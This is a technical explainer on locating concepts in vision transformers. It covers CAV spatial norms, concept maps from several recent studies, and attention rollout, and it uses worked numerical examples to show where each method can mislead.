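A CAV computed from the [CLS] token or from averaged tokens has no spatial norms, because it has one weight per channel and no weights for separate locations. It can still contain information about location, as described above, but its norm cannot show which location. A convolutional network has the same problem after average pooling.

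Spatial norms can be computed for a vision transformer if the classifier is trained on all patch tokens. It then learns separate weights for every position, and the norm at each position is the length of that position's slice of 768 weights. The full vector is not too large for this, because its size is of the same order of magnitude as the output of the last stage of a ResNet-50, which has 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 numbers for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. So if spatial norms cannot be used for transformers, the reason must be what the norms mean, since they can be computed.

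Another option is to train one set of 768 weights on individual patch tokens and apply it at every position. This produces a concept map, which scores each position in a particular image, but it doesn't produce spatial norms because the weights are the same at every position.

### How mixing separates position from place

In a convolutional layer, a long CAV slice at the left means that activations at the left help to separate images with the concept from images without it. Those activations depend mostly on the left side of the image, so we can reasonably conclude that the concept was there. For patch tokens, a long slice still means that the tokens at those positions help to separate the images, but attention may have brought the information there from other positions.

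Consider an image with a 2 × 2 grid of patches and tokens with two channels. The first channel is 1 if the patch is striped. The second records the side on which the stripes lie, with 1 for left and −1 for right, which the model can work out from its position embeddings. A plain patch has the token (0, 0). Now let one attention head mix the tokens, with an attention matrix in which all 16 entries are 0.25, and leave out the residual connection for the moment:

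| Position | Stripes on the left, before | Stripes on the left, after | Stripes on the right, before | Stripes on the right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Top right | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Bottom left | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Bottom right | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) |

Suppose the negative images are all plain, and the CAV is the average positive activation minus the average negative activation. The CAV slices are then the same as the numbers in the table. Before attention, the spatial norms of "stripes on the left" are 1.4 at the two left positions and 0 at the two right ones. After attention, the norms are 0.71 at all four positions for both "stripes on the left" and "stripes on the right", so the two maps are identical.

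The two CAVs themselves still differ, and a TCAV score can detect this. Suppose the score of a class "stripes on the left" has the gradient (0.2, 1) at every position. The left CAV then gives

S = 4 × (0.2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 2.4

and the right CAV gives

S = 4 × (0.2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5) = −1.6.

If the gradients are similar in all images of the class, the TCAV scores are 1 for the left CAV and 0 for the right one. This is an extreme version of the difference that Nicolson and colleagues found in their ViT, and it occurs here even though the spatial norms are completely flat. Their result therefore provides no evidence about whether reshaped norms would work.

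In a convolutional network, flat average norms suggest that a concept vector doesn't depend on location. The example shows that this inference can fail in a ViT. Uneven norms can also mislead. If each token in the example took its content entirely from its neighbour in the same row, the stripes on the left would produce slices with large norms on the right, and the map would show clear contrast but highlight the wrong half of the image.

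A residual connection slows this levelling but does not prevent it. If each layer adds the head's output to the tokens in the example, the ratio of the left norms to the right norms is 3 to 1 after one layer, 5 to 3 after two and 9 to 7 after three.

Patch tokens in trained models usually keep information about their own patches until the last few layers, so reshaped norms have a reasonable chance of following a concept's location in early and middle layers. High-norm tokens also add error because their positions vary between images. The early stages of Swin should be a better candidate than a plain ViT.

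### Why a long slice need not contribute much

Nicolson and colleagues describe spatial norms as showing which regions contribute most to the directional derivative. Writing the derivative as a sum over positions shows how far this is justified. Let v_p be the CAV slice at position p and g_p the gradient of the class score at that position. Then

S = Σₚ g_p · v_p

Each term is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle θ_p between the vectors:

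g_p · v_p = ‖g_p‖ ‖v_p‖ cos θ_p

The cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the size of a term cannot exceed ‖g_p‖ ‖v_p‖. The spatial norm is only the ‖v_p‖ factor. If ‖v_p‖ is zero, the position contributes nothing, regardless of the gradient. If it is large, the contribution can be large and positive, large and negative, or zero.

Here is the CAV from the first example again, now with the gradients of one image:

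| Location | CAV slice | Spatial norm | Gradient | Length of gradient | Largest possible contribution | Actual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (3, 4) | 5 | (4, −3) | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Top right | (0, 0) | 0 | (6, 8) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | (3, −3) | 4.2 | (1, −1) | 1.4 | 6 | 6 |
| Bottom right | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (12, 16) | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The location whose slice has the largest norm contributes nothing, because the gradient there is perpendicular to the slice. The bottom right contributes most, although its norm is only a tenth of the largest. The norm alone determines the contribution only at the top right, where the norm is zero and the contribution must therefore be zero too.

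This limitation also applies to convolutional networks, but comparing locations is safer when their gradients have similar lengths, because the largest possible contributions are then roughly proportional to the spatial norms. In the last layer of a convolutional network that ends in average pooling and a linear classifier, the gradient is the same at every location. It is also the same for every image, which makes the TCAV score of a single CAV exactly 0 or 1, so Nicolson and colleagues don't use that layer for TCAV. In earlier layers, the gradients can differ between locations.

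Unequal gradients are more likely in a ViT that reads the class from [CLS], because its patch tokens affect the class score only through attention. Within one head, the gradient that reaches a patch through its value vector is proportional to the patch's attention weight. If the attention weight from [CLS] is 30% for one patch and 0.3% for another, this part of the gradient is a hundred times larger for the first patch, other things being equal. Two CAV slices with equal norms at these positions could therefore have very different effects on S. The attention weights also change from image to image, while the spatial norms stay the same.

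In a [CLS] model, the gradient of the class score with respect to the final patch tokens is zero, so the sensitivity S and the TCAV score are zero for every CAV trained on those tokens. The spatial norms of such a CAV can still form a clear pattern, because the classifier is trained without the class score. The norms might show where the concept can be decoded, but they cannot show which positions contribute to the TCAV score.

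The slice lengths also depend on the scale of the activations. If a concept produces activations twice as large at one position as at another, the difference-of-averages method used above gives the first position a slice twice as long. Shared filters keep these scales broadly comparable across positions in a convolutional layer, at least away from the image borders, but the scales can vary more in a ViT. Normalising each channel at each position across the probe images before training would remove some of this variation.

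### How to test reshaped norms

The two problems need separate tests. One should check whether a long slice marks where the concept appears in the image, and the other whether it marks a position that contributes to the TCAV score.

For the first, researchers could repeat the experiment with restricted probe sets on flattened patch tokens. Elements suits this because its objects can be placed in any part of the image, without grey areas that might themselves affect the tokens. They would train CAVs for "striped left", "striped right", "striped top" and "striped bottom" at several layers, with around 30 random negative sets each, and average the norms. A simple measure is the share of the total squared norm that falls in the correct half of the grid. In the 2 × 2 example, this share is 99% for the original CAV and would be 50% for a flat map.

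Several controls are necessary. CAVs that separate two random sets would show how large the slice norms are without any concept. This baseline matters because norms are never negative, so averaging them doesn't cancel noise. An unrestricted "striped" set should give a flat average. Running the method on a ResNet-50 with the same probe images would show how well it performs on a model where it is expected to work. The CAVs also need to be accurate on new images; Nicolson and colleagues required at least 90% accuracy in most of their experiments. Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* that concept vectors often produce noisy and inconsistent activations, so this accuracy may be harder to achieve consistently in transformers.

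The norms alone could not explain a negative result. Nicolson and colleagues used another check in convolutional networks that would help here: they compared the dot products a · v for images with stripes on the left and on the right. If the left CAV gives consistently higher values for the left-hand images, it depends on location, whether or not its norms reveal this. The check needs no grid, so it also works for CAVs trained on [CLS]. Together, the two measurements distinguish four outcomes:

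| Spatial norms | Do dot products separate left from right? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the concept | Yes | The tokens at these positions still represent these places well enough |
| Flat | Yes | The channels encode the location, but the positions don't |
| High in the wrong place | Yes | Attention has moved the information |
| Flat | No | The CAV has not captured the location |

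Even the first outcome would not rule out some mixing. As with Grad-CAM, a more direct check is to alter the pixels of one patch and measure how each term a_p · v_p changes, where a_p is the token at position p. If token positions still correspond to places in the image, the largest change should usually occur at the altered patch. If the changes spread across the grid, a large norm for v_p doesn't show where in the image the information came from, even when the average norms are higher in the correct half.

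Checking for the second problem requires the gradients. For each image of a class, researchers can calculate all the terms g_p · v_p, average their absolute values over the images, and compare the resulting ranking of positions with the ranking by spatial norm. They can also set one slice of the CAV to zero at a time and count the images for which the sign of S changes, since only sign changes affect the TCAV score. If the rankings disagree, the terms are better than the norms for mapping what contributes to the score. Unlike spatial norms, such a map needs a class and a set of images. It would still show positions in the token grid, so it also depends on the result of the pixel test.

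## How else can a named concept be located in a vision transformer?

Most attempts to find a named concept in a ViT use concept maps instead of spatial norms. A concept map scores each patch token of an image against a single direction, which is a vector with the same dimension as the token.

### One direction for every position

Let v be the direction and z_p the token at position p. The score at that position is

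s_p = v · z_p

Suppose the direction for "striped" is v = (0.6, 0.8), and two images have these tokens on a 2 × 2 grid:

| Position | Token in image A | Score | Token in image B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (3, 4) | 5 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Top right | (0, 0) | 0 | (3, 4) | 5 |
| Bottom left | (4, −3) | 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |
| Bottom right | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (4, −3) | 0 |

The map is brightest at the top left for image A and at the top right for image B. The token (4, −3) has the same length as (3, 4) but scores 0 because it is perpendicular to v. The direction v is the same at all four positions, so its spatial norm would be 1 at each.

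A concept map shows which tokens of a particular photograph match "striped", while spatial norms show whether the concept vector gives more weight to certain positions. A shared direction can still encode "stripes on the left" through channels that carry position, but its flat norms will not show this. Detecting this bias requires the left-right comparison of scores described in the previous section.

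Mixing by attention affects both. A token can score high because of content that came from another patch.

### Learning the direction from whole images or from regions

*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) turns an ordinary CAV into a single direction shared across locations. It averages a layer's activations over images that contain the concept and subtracts the average for random images, which gives one weight per channel and location. It then averages each channel's weights over all locations to get a "pooled CAV".

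The example CAV from the previous section had the slices (3, 4), (0, 0), (3, −3) and (0.3, 0.4). Pooling averages these into (1.575, 0.35). The weights 4 and −3 in the second channel nearly cancel, so pooling discards the differences between locations that spatial norms show.

With pₖ as the pooled weight of channel k, the concept map is

M(x, y) = ReLU(Σₖ pₖ fₖ(x, y))

De Santis and colleagues set the brightness scale from the example images instead of from each map's own maximum. They show a typical high value in the maps of positive examples at full brightness and the corresponding value for negative examples as black, so an image without the concept can stay dark.

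They also estimate how much a concept contributes to a class score by adding up the gradients along a path from all-zero activations to the real ones, counting mainly the channels and locations that match the concept.

To test the method, the researchers trained small networks to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras. The share of training images with a letter tag that gave away the class varied from 0 to 100% between networks. They then put the wrong tags on 200 test images per class. As the share of tagged training images rose, accuracy on these test images fell, and the estimated contributions largely followed the networks' shift from relying on objects to relying on tags. In the network trained only on tagged images, the estimated contribution of the "Z" tag for zebras was close to zero, which was correct because the network called any image without a "C" or "T" tag a zebra.

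That is good evidence that the method works in convolutional networks, but De Santis and colleagues did not test it on a transformer. Their other models were ResNet50V2, InceptionV3 and VGG16. They suggest patch tokens as a natural way to extend the method to ViTs, but warn that mixing makes the locations less reliable. They leave the evaluation to a future study.

Whole images also contain background, which can end up in the concept vector. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) builds its vectors from outlined regions instead. A language model lists attributes, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model outlines each one in photographs. Discarding attributes that appear too rarely or cover too little of the object leaves 3,602 concepts for ImageNet. Each vector is the average activation of 100 regions with the concept minus the average of 100 regions with other concepts.

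The method obtains a region's activations differently in each architecture. In a convolutional network, it carries the region's mask through every layer and keeps only activations that come from pixels inside it, apart from some padding at the edge. In a ViT, it processes the whole image and averages the layer 6 tokens that overlap the region. Those tokens have already exchanged information with the rest of the image, so a ViT's vector for "yellow beak" can include more of the bird than a convolutional network's vector does.

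Elisha and colleagues produce concept maps only for convolutional networks. They describe localisation in ViTs as an open challenge, because positions in a ViT lack a reliable spatial correspondence. They did evaluate the vectors themselves on both kinds of model:

| Model | Match with new regions | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.68 | 51.2 | 8.7 |
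| DenseNet121 | 0.69 | 51.4 | 8.7 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 0.67 | 51.4 | 8.7 |
| ViT-B | 0.53 | 35.3 | 10.4 |
| ViT-S | 0.51 | 34.3 | 10.5 |

The first column is the average cosine similarity between a concept's vector and regions held back from training. Insertion and deletion summarise how the model's output changes as the researchers reveal or mask an image's concepts, starting with the most important.

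The ViTs did worse on all three measures. Part of the gap could arise because the researchers ranked concepts by TCAV scores in the ViTs and mostly by image-specific importance in the other models. But this can't be the whole explanation, because ACE, an older method in the same comparison, uses TCAV scores for every model, and its insertion score still fell from 44.9 on ResNet50 to 31.0 on ViT-B. The gap could also arise because architectures react differently to masked images, whatever the quality of the concept vectors.

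The benefit of outlined regions is clearer within a single model. When Elisha and colleagues built the vectors for ResNet50 from whole images, as Visual-TCAV does, the heatmaps' insertion score fell from 59.2 to 57.0 and their deletion score worsened from 8.3 to 10.6. In ViT-B, their vectors matched new regions with a score of 0.53, compared with 0.34 to 0.42 for three older methods. This comparison favours their method, because they embedded the test regions in the same way as the regions used to build their vectors.

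### Fitting a separate direction to each image

A single direction may be too simple for a concept such as "car" if the model represents near and distant cars differently. Mikriukov and colleagues therefore fit a separate vector for each combination of image and concept, which they call a Local Concept Embedding. For a ViT-B/16, the procedure is:

1. Arrange the patch tokens from a feed-forward layer's output in the 14 × 14 patch grid.
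2. Start with 768 weights, one per channel and all set to zero, and use them to calculate a concept map.
3. Scale the map to 100 × 100 and convert each value to a number m between 0 and 1.
4. Compare the map with a hand-drawn mask of the concept and adjust the weights to improve the agreement. Repeat this 50 times.

The measure of agreement is the average over all pixels of

α · m · c + (1 − α)(1 − m)(1 − c)

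Here c is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, and α is the share of the image outside the mask. If a car covers 20% of the image, α is 0.8. The car's total weight is then 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the background's is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so a fit that misses small objects cannot succeed. Mikriukov and colleagues print this expression as a loss to minimise, but it is highest when the prediction is right, so a minus sign appears to be missing.

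The tests covered ViT-B/16, Swin and DETR, an object detector that combines a convolutional network with a transformer, as well as three purely convolutional models. Across these models, the local vectors segmented concepts about as well as established methods that learn one vector from a whole dataset. The vectors also worked for finding photographs with a similar concept and background, a task at which DETR did best and EfficientNet, a convolutional network, did worst. Tokens arranged as a grid can therefore hold usable information about concepts.

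However, the fit can be unstable. When the weights in DETR started at one instead of zero, the fit failed completely in 0.7% to 96.6% of images, depending on the transformer layer. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend starting at zero.

High agreement on the fitted image is weak evidence that the model represents the concept. The vector has 768 adjustable weights, but the ViT-B/16 grid has only 196 tokens. Unless some tokens are linear combinations of others, every set of scores has a vector that produces it, even for a random pattern of patches. Mikriukov and colleagues argue that a linear model is too simple to overfit, but this argument is weak when there are more weights than tokens. In practice, limited training and similar tokens may restrict the fit. Repeating the procedure with shuffled masks would show how much of the agreement comes from the vector's flexibility.

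Mikriukov and colleagues clustered the local vectors and found separate groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. The average of each cluster can serve as a concept direction for new images. These averages segmented concepts slightly but consistently better than methods that use one vector for the whole dataset, which suggests that a single "car" direction loses information.

### Following a concept back from [CLS]

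A concept vector can also describe the [CLS] token. Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, use this to locate a concept without any masks. They take a few example images, such as ten photographs of dogs, and average the final [CLS] tokens into a concept vector c. For a new image, they calculate the similarity

g = [CLS] · c

and ask how much each token contributed to it. Let Tᵢ be the normalised token of patch i as it enters the last attention layer. Its score is the token times the gradient of the similarity:

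Sᵢ = Tᵢ · ∂g/∂Tᵢ

A simplified model shows how this relates to a concept map. Assume a single attention head with fixed attention weights Aᵢ from [CLS], and leave out the residual connection and the feed-forward layer. If the matrix W converts a token into what attention adds to [CLS], then g is the sum of Aᵢ (WTᵢ) · c over all tokens. The score becomes

Sᵢ = Aᵢ (u · Tᵢ), where u = Wᵀc

This is an ordinary concept map for the direction u, multiplied by [CLS]'s attention weight on each patch. In a real model, changing a token also changes the attention weights, which adds another term.

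Multiplying by attention ties the map to the model's output, since a patch that gets little attention from [CLS] gets a low score. But it also brings back the problem of attention sinks. In the earlier example, a high-norm outlier in an empty background patch received 31.5% of the attention, and each object patch received 1.6%. If the outlier matched the concept at 0.1 and an object patch matched it at 1, their scores would be about 0.032 and 0.016, so the background patch would be twice as bright as the object patch.

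Brocki and colleagues worked mainly with DINO, which has no high-norm tokens, so their main results come from favourable conditions. They also applied the method to DINOv2, DeiT and SWAG, a model trained to predict hashtags. To benchmark the method, they blurred pixels in order of importance, checked whether maps for different classes in the same photograph differed, and counted near-zero scores. Their method did better than seven others, including Grad-CAM and plain attention.

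These benchmarks used the score of a known class in place of g, so they support the concept version only indirectly. The concept version has another weakness: its vector is a plain average of examples, so it includes whatever the [CLS] tokens of all photographs have in common. Subtracting the average of random images would remove this shared part. Brocki and colleagues also note that the method explains only the last transformer block. It does not trace the information a token received from other patches in earlier blocks.

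### Why one study found diffuse maps

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to convolutional networks and a ViT, with very different results. The method starts with concept names instead of example images. A language model proposes 25 short descriptions for each class, such as "pointy ears" for cats. The researchers draw a small red circle at each location of an image in turn and use CLIP to measure how well the circled image matches each description. These scores form a matrix S with one row per location and one column per concept.

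They then keep S fixed and look for a matrix W of concept directions that reconstructs the model's activations A:

A ≈ SWᵀ, where no entry of W is negative

For a new image, they keep W fixed and calculate how much of each direction is needed at each location. These amounts, which also cannot be negative, form the concept maps.

On ResNet34, the maps fell on named parts such as the neck of a guitar. For the ViT-B/16, the researchers used the patch tokens of the second-to-last block and let the last block and the classifier finish the calculation. Both tests covered the same 500 ImageNet classes, and higher values are better in every row:

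| Measure | ResNet34 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction after reconstruction | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Prediction restored by inserting concepts | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Prediction lost by deleting concepts | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The ViT maps were diffuse and often fell on the background. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, the one for "cold blooded" covered the rocks and water around a crocodile, and the one for "hunting stance" covered an entire photograph of a bear. The maps were better for some concepts defined by colour or texture, such as "yellow peel" on a banana.

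Akash and colleagues give three reasons: patch tokens lack the consistent spatial structure of feature maps, attention mixes global information into them, and the prediction comes from [CLS]. The third explains the deletion score of 0.02, because they kept the [CLS] token from the normal run, and that token already contained most of the information the classifier needed.

The two scores of 0.98 don't establish that the method reconstructed the ViT's patch tokens well. If deleting concepts from those tokens hardly changes the prediction, a poor reconstruction of them would hardly change it either.

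Another possible cause, which the study does not discuss, is that the product of two non-negative matrices cannot contain negative values. ResNet34's activations are never negative because they have passed through a ReLU, but a ViT's tokens contain both positive and negative values. For the token (2, −3), the closest possible approximation is (2, 0), which misses 9 of the token's squared length of 13. If a token's values are spread evenly around zero, the product cannot capture about half of its squared length. Akash and colleagues state that their method runs on patch tokens without modification, so this restriction may account for part of the failure.

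Maps were also misplaced in a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-Small. On photographs of skin lesions, its concepts fell mainly on the lesion's border and the surrounding skin, and the deletion score was only 0.42. ConvNeXt's activations can also be negative, although the medical images may be the main reason for the poor result. Researchers could separate the effect of mixing from that of the sign restriction by repeating the ViT test with concept directions that can take negative values.

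### Does matrix factorisation work on patch tokens?

Akash and colleagues also claim that earlier methods of this type "do not apply to patch tokens at all". One of these methods is *CRAFT* (2022), which discovers concepts without being given names. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which splits a matrix of activations into two smaller matrices:

A ≈ UWᵀ, where no entry of U or W is negative

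Each row of A describes one image or part of an image, each column of W is a concept direction, and U records how strongly each concept is present. Both U and W are learned, unlike in the language-based method. For convolutional networks, CRAFT first averages the activations over all locations.

The claim is correct for plain NMF, which cannot handle negative activations. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (2024) reports the same obstacle but solves it with convex NMF, a variant whose factors are weighted averages of the data and so can be negative where the data are. The study uses it to group tubelets, regions tracked across several video frames.

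Another variant, semi-NMF, requires only U to be non-negative. It can represent the token (2, −3) because a concept direction can be (2, −3) itself. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) applies semi-NMF to the [CLS] tokens of ViTs instead of their patch tokens. It cuts each image into 16 squares of 64 × 64 pixels, enlarges each square to the model's input size and runs it through the model separately.

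Passing each square of the image through the model separately avoids the problem of mixed tokens, because any concept found in a square's [CLS] token must come from that square. The locations are coarse, though, and the model processes each part without its surroundings, so an enlarged beak may produce different activations from a beak on a bird.

Elisha and colleagues' results for ICE, another method based on NMF, also contradict the claim that these methods have no use in ViTs. On ViT-B and ViT-S, ICE had the lowest match with new regions of the four methods compared, at 0.34 and 0.33, but it was also lowest or tied for lowest on most of the scores for convolutional networks.

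Factorisation can therefore be applied to transformers if the variant allows negative values. However, Akash and colleagues obtained diffuse maps, so the factors of patch tokens may still not fall on the right parts of a photograph.

### Reliable signals in a few tokens

Even a good concept direction can produce a map that misses much of the concept's region. Goldberg and colleagues scored every token against concept vectors and compared tokens inside labelled regions with tokens from images without the concept. On OpenSurfaces, a collection of photographs with labelled materials and surfaces, the two groups became easier to separate with depth, up to the middle layers. At best, only about 40% of the tokens inside a concept's regions scored higher than 98% of the tokens from images without the concept, though most images with the concept had at least one token above that threshold.

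Goldberg and colleagues call the few tokens with extremely high scores SuperActivators. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the maps for "animal" and "person" both highlighted the dog, but only the "animal" map contained SuperActivators.

They used this to decide whether an image contains a concept, by checking whether the highest token score exceeds a threshold. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which processes images and text. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of images containing the concept that the method finds, and a perfect score is 1.

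| Dataset | Highest-scoring token | Average of all tokens | [CLS] | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Pascal | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

For most concepts, detection worked best when the threshold was set so that only the top 5 to 10% of scores inside the concept's regions exceeded it. A lower threshold captured more of the concept's tokens but also produced more false alarms. Goldberg and colleagues report similar patterns for CLIP ViT-L/14, so the effect is not limited to Llama.

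They explain the pattern with a model of an attention head that responds to a concept and also writes it. If token i has concept score sᵢ, the head changes it to

sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ

where the attention weights αᵢⱼ are the softmax over j of γsᵢsⱼ, and λ and γ set the strength of the head. Tokens with high scores therefore attend most to other tokens with high scores. Here is an example with 20 tokens and λ = γ = 1:

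| | Strongest token | Second token | Each of the other 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After one layer | 3.46 | 1.62 | 0.15 |
| After two layers | 6.91 | 4.75 | 0.65 |

In the first layer, the gap between the two strongest tokens grows by 84%, while the gap between the second token and the rest grows by 47%. In the second layer, both high-scoring tokens attend mainly to the strongest one, so they receive similar additions, and the second token's score rises from 47% to 69% of the strongest token's. Goldberg and colleagues argue that real models are too shallow and too noisy for this levelling to finish. Consistent with their account, disabling heads of this kind reduced the gap between the highest scores and the rest more than disabling random heads did.

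The theory does not explain why some tokens have higher scores to begin with. It also implies that a head strengthens the concept in a few tokens by copying content from other tokens, so a very high score is partly the result of mixing. In a concept map, such a score can therefore be a reliable sign that the concept is in the image without showing precisely where it is.

Detection scores don't measure how well SuperActivators locate a concept, because the highest-scoring token counts as correct wherever it lies in the image. Goldberg and colleagues therefore also ran a localisation test. They averaged an image's SuperActivators and used nine existing heatmap methods to find which parts of the image contributed to similarity with that average. On COCO, for all nine methods, these heatmaps matched the labelled regions at least as well as heatmaps for the general concept vector, which had F1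 scores of only 0.35 to 0.49.

### Which conditions favour a usable map

None of these studies varies the layer, training method, supervision and measure one at a time in the same ViT, but the differences between their results give some guidance.

The layer probably matters, and a middle layer is the safer choice for a plain concept map. Elisha and colleagues chose the middle of the network, and the separation that Goldberg and colleagues measured levelled off there. The diffuse maps came from the second-to-last block of a ViT-B/16, where tokens have had more opportunity to absorb content from elsewhere. Brocki and colleagues also worked near the end of the network, but their maps estimate contributions to [CLS], not just the presence of a concept in each token.

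Outlined regions help because they exclude the background when the direction is learned. The direct evidence is the ResNet50 comparison by Elisha and colleagues. The argument should also apply to ViTs, although attention mixes some background information back in. The language-based method has no outlines and relies on CLIP's response to a red circle, which may be unreliable for descriptions such as "cold blooded".

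The evidence on training methods is weaker. DINO worked well for Brocki and colleagues, but Shi and colleagues found that the DINO patch most similar to [CLS] lay on the object in fewer than half of images.

The choice of measure may explain much of the contrast. Detecting a concept somewhere in an image is easier than outlining it, and fitting a vector to a mask is easier than predicting a mask for a new image. The diffuse maps came from a harder task, placing named parts on photographs without any outlines to learn from. A high detection or fitting score therefore gives little reason to expect the same ViT to place "large ears" on the ears.

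## What do attention maps and attribution methods built for transformers show?

A concept map shows where one named property appears in an image, but users often just want to know which parts of the image led the model to its answer. A vision transformer seems to provide this information without any extra tool, because every layer computes how much weight each token gives to every other token.

### Attention weights as a ready-made heatmap

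In a ViT-B/16 that predicts the class from the [CLS] token, each of the 12 heads in the last layer assigns an attention weight from [CLS] to every patch token. Averaging these weights over the heads and arranging them in the patch grid produces a 14 × 14 heatmap, known as raw attention. Computing it requires no gradients or second run of the model. The weights, including the one from [CLS] to itself, add up to 1, so they look like percentages of credit.

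The model also uses the attention weights in its computation. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that attention-based maps are closer to this computation than gradient-based ones, because the attention matrices govern how information travels from the patches to [CLS].

Such a map can still mislead. Suppose a photograph shows a dog catching a frisbee on a lawn, and one head passes information from three patches to [CLS]. Each patch's value vector has two numbers, which are the amounts it adds to the "dog" and "frisbee" scores per unit of attention. The remaining attention weight of 0.1 goes to [CLS] itself.

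| Patch | Attention weight | Value | Added to "dog" | Added to "frisbee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.6 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Dog | 0.2 | (4, 0) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Frisbee | 0.1 | (−2, 5) | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The grass is three times as bright as the dog in the attention map, but it has the smallest effect on the "dog" score. The map shows only the attention weights, while the model multiplies each weight by the patch's value vector. Multiplying each weight by the length of that vector corrects for size and gives 0.08 for the grass, 0.8 for the dog and 0.54 for the frisbee. These results still don't show whether a patch raises or lowers the "dog" score, so they don't show that the frisbee patch lowers it.

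The map would also be identical if the user asked about "frisbee" instead of "dog", because the model computes its attention weights before any class scores. This is a serious fault if the user wants to know why the model preferred one class to another. It matters less for a photograph of a single object, where a map of everything the model used may be enough. Class-discriminative attention maps, covered in the previous section, avoid this fault by using the gradient of a class score.

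Finally, the last layer is only the last step, and the patch tokens that [CLS] attends to there may already contain information from elsewhere in the image. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) accept that equating attention with explanation is wrong, but they consider attention a useful starting point when traced back through all the layers.

### Attention rollout

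Their method, attention rollout, treats the attention weights as proportions. If W is a layer's attention matrix, averaged over the heads, and V holds the tokens that enter the layer, then the residual connection and attention together give

V + WV = (W + I)V

where I is the identity matrix, which stands for each token's own earlier content. Halving the sum makes each row add up to 1 again:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

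The rollout for a model with L layers is the product of these matrices, with the last layer on the left:

R = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

The [CLS] row of R gives the heatmap. Each entry sums the strengths of all paths from one input token to the final [CLS] token, where a path's strength is the product of the weights along it. *GMAR* (2025), which proposes a gradient-driven version of rollout, writes the formula without the two factors of 0.5. Omitting them multiplies every entry by the same number, so the heatmap looks the same after scaling.

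Take a model with two layers and three tokens: [CLS], patch A and patch B. The attention weights are:

| | from [CLS] | from A | from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, to [CLS] | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, to A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 1, to B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, to [CLS] | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Only the [CLS] row of layer 2 matters, since only [CLS] goes to the classifier. Raw attention gives A a weight of 0.7 and B a weight of 0.1, but in layer 1, most of A's input came from B.

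Mixing in the identity matrix changes the layer 2 row for [CLS] to (0.6, 0.35, 0.05). The rows of layer 1 become (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), (0.05, 0.55, 0.4) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9). The rollout scores are therefore

A: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.225

B: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.215

The two patches now have nearly equal scores, and the largest part of B's score, 0.14, reached [CLS] through A. The remaining 0.56 belongs to the initial [CLS] token, which has no position in the heatmap.

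Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text. They trained a small transformer with six layers to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. To measure how much each word mattered, they replaced one word at a time with a marker for an unknown word and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They then calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the [CLS] attention scores over 2,000 sentences:

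| | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Their second method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the largest flow that can pass between an input token and [CLS], so the narrowest pipe limits each path. In the example above, A and B would both score 0.45. The amount of computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so it is large for images.

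Rollout's advantage was much smaller in a larger language model trained to classify film reviews. In the last layer, the correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow.

### What rollout leaves out

Rollout accounts for the path information takes through the layers, but it still ignores the values, so a token with a large attention weight scores highly even if its value vector is close to zero. It also leaves out the feed-forward layers. Its entries are all positive, so evidence against a class looks the same as evidence for it, and the map is the same for every class. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as describing how information propagates through attention, not how the tokens themselves develop.

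The fixed half for the residual connection is another weakness. In the example, the ranking of the two patches depends on it:

| Share given to attention in each layer | [CLS] | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no residual) | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| 50% (rollout) | 0.56 | 0.225 | 0.215 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Patch B scores more than six times as high as patch A in the first row and about a third as high in the last. In trained models, the balance between a token's existing content and what a layer adds to it differs between layers and between [CLS] and the patch tokens, as the 2021 comparison with convolutional networks found, so one constant cannot be right for all of them.

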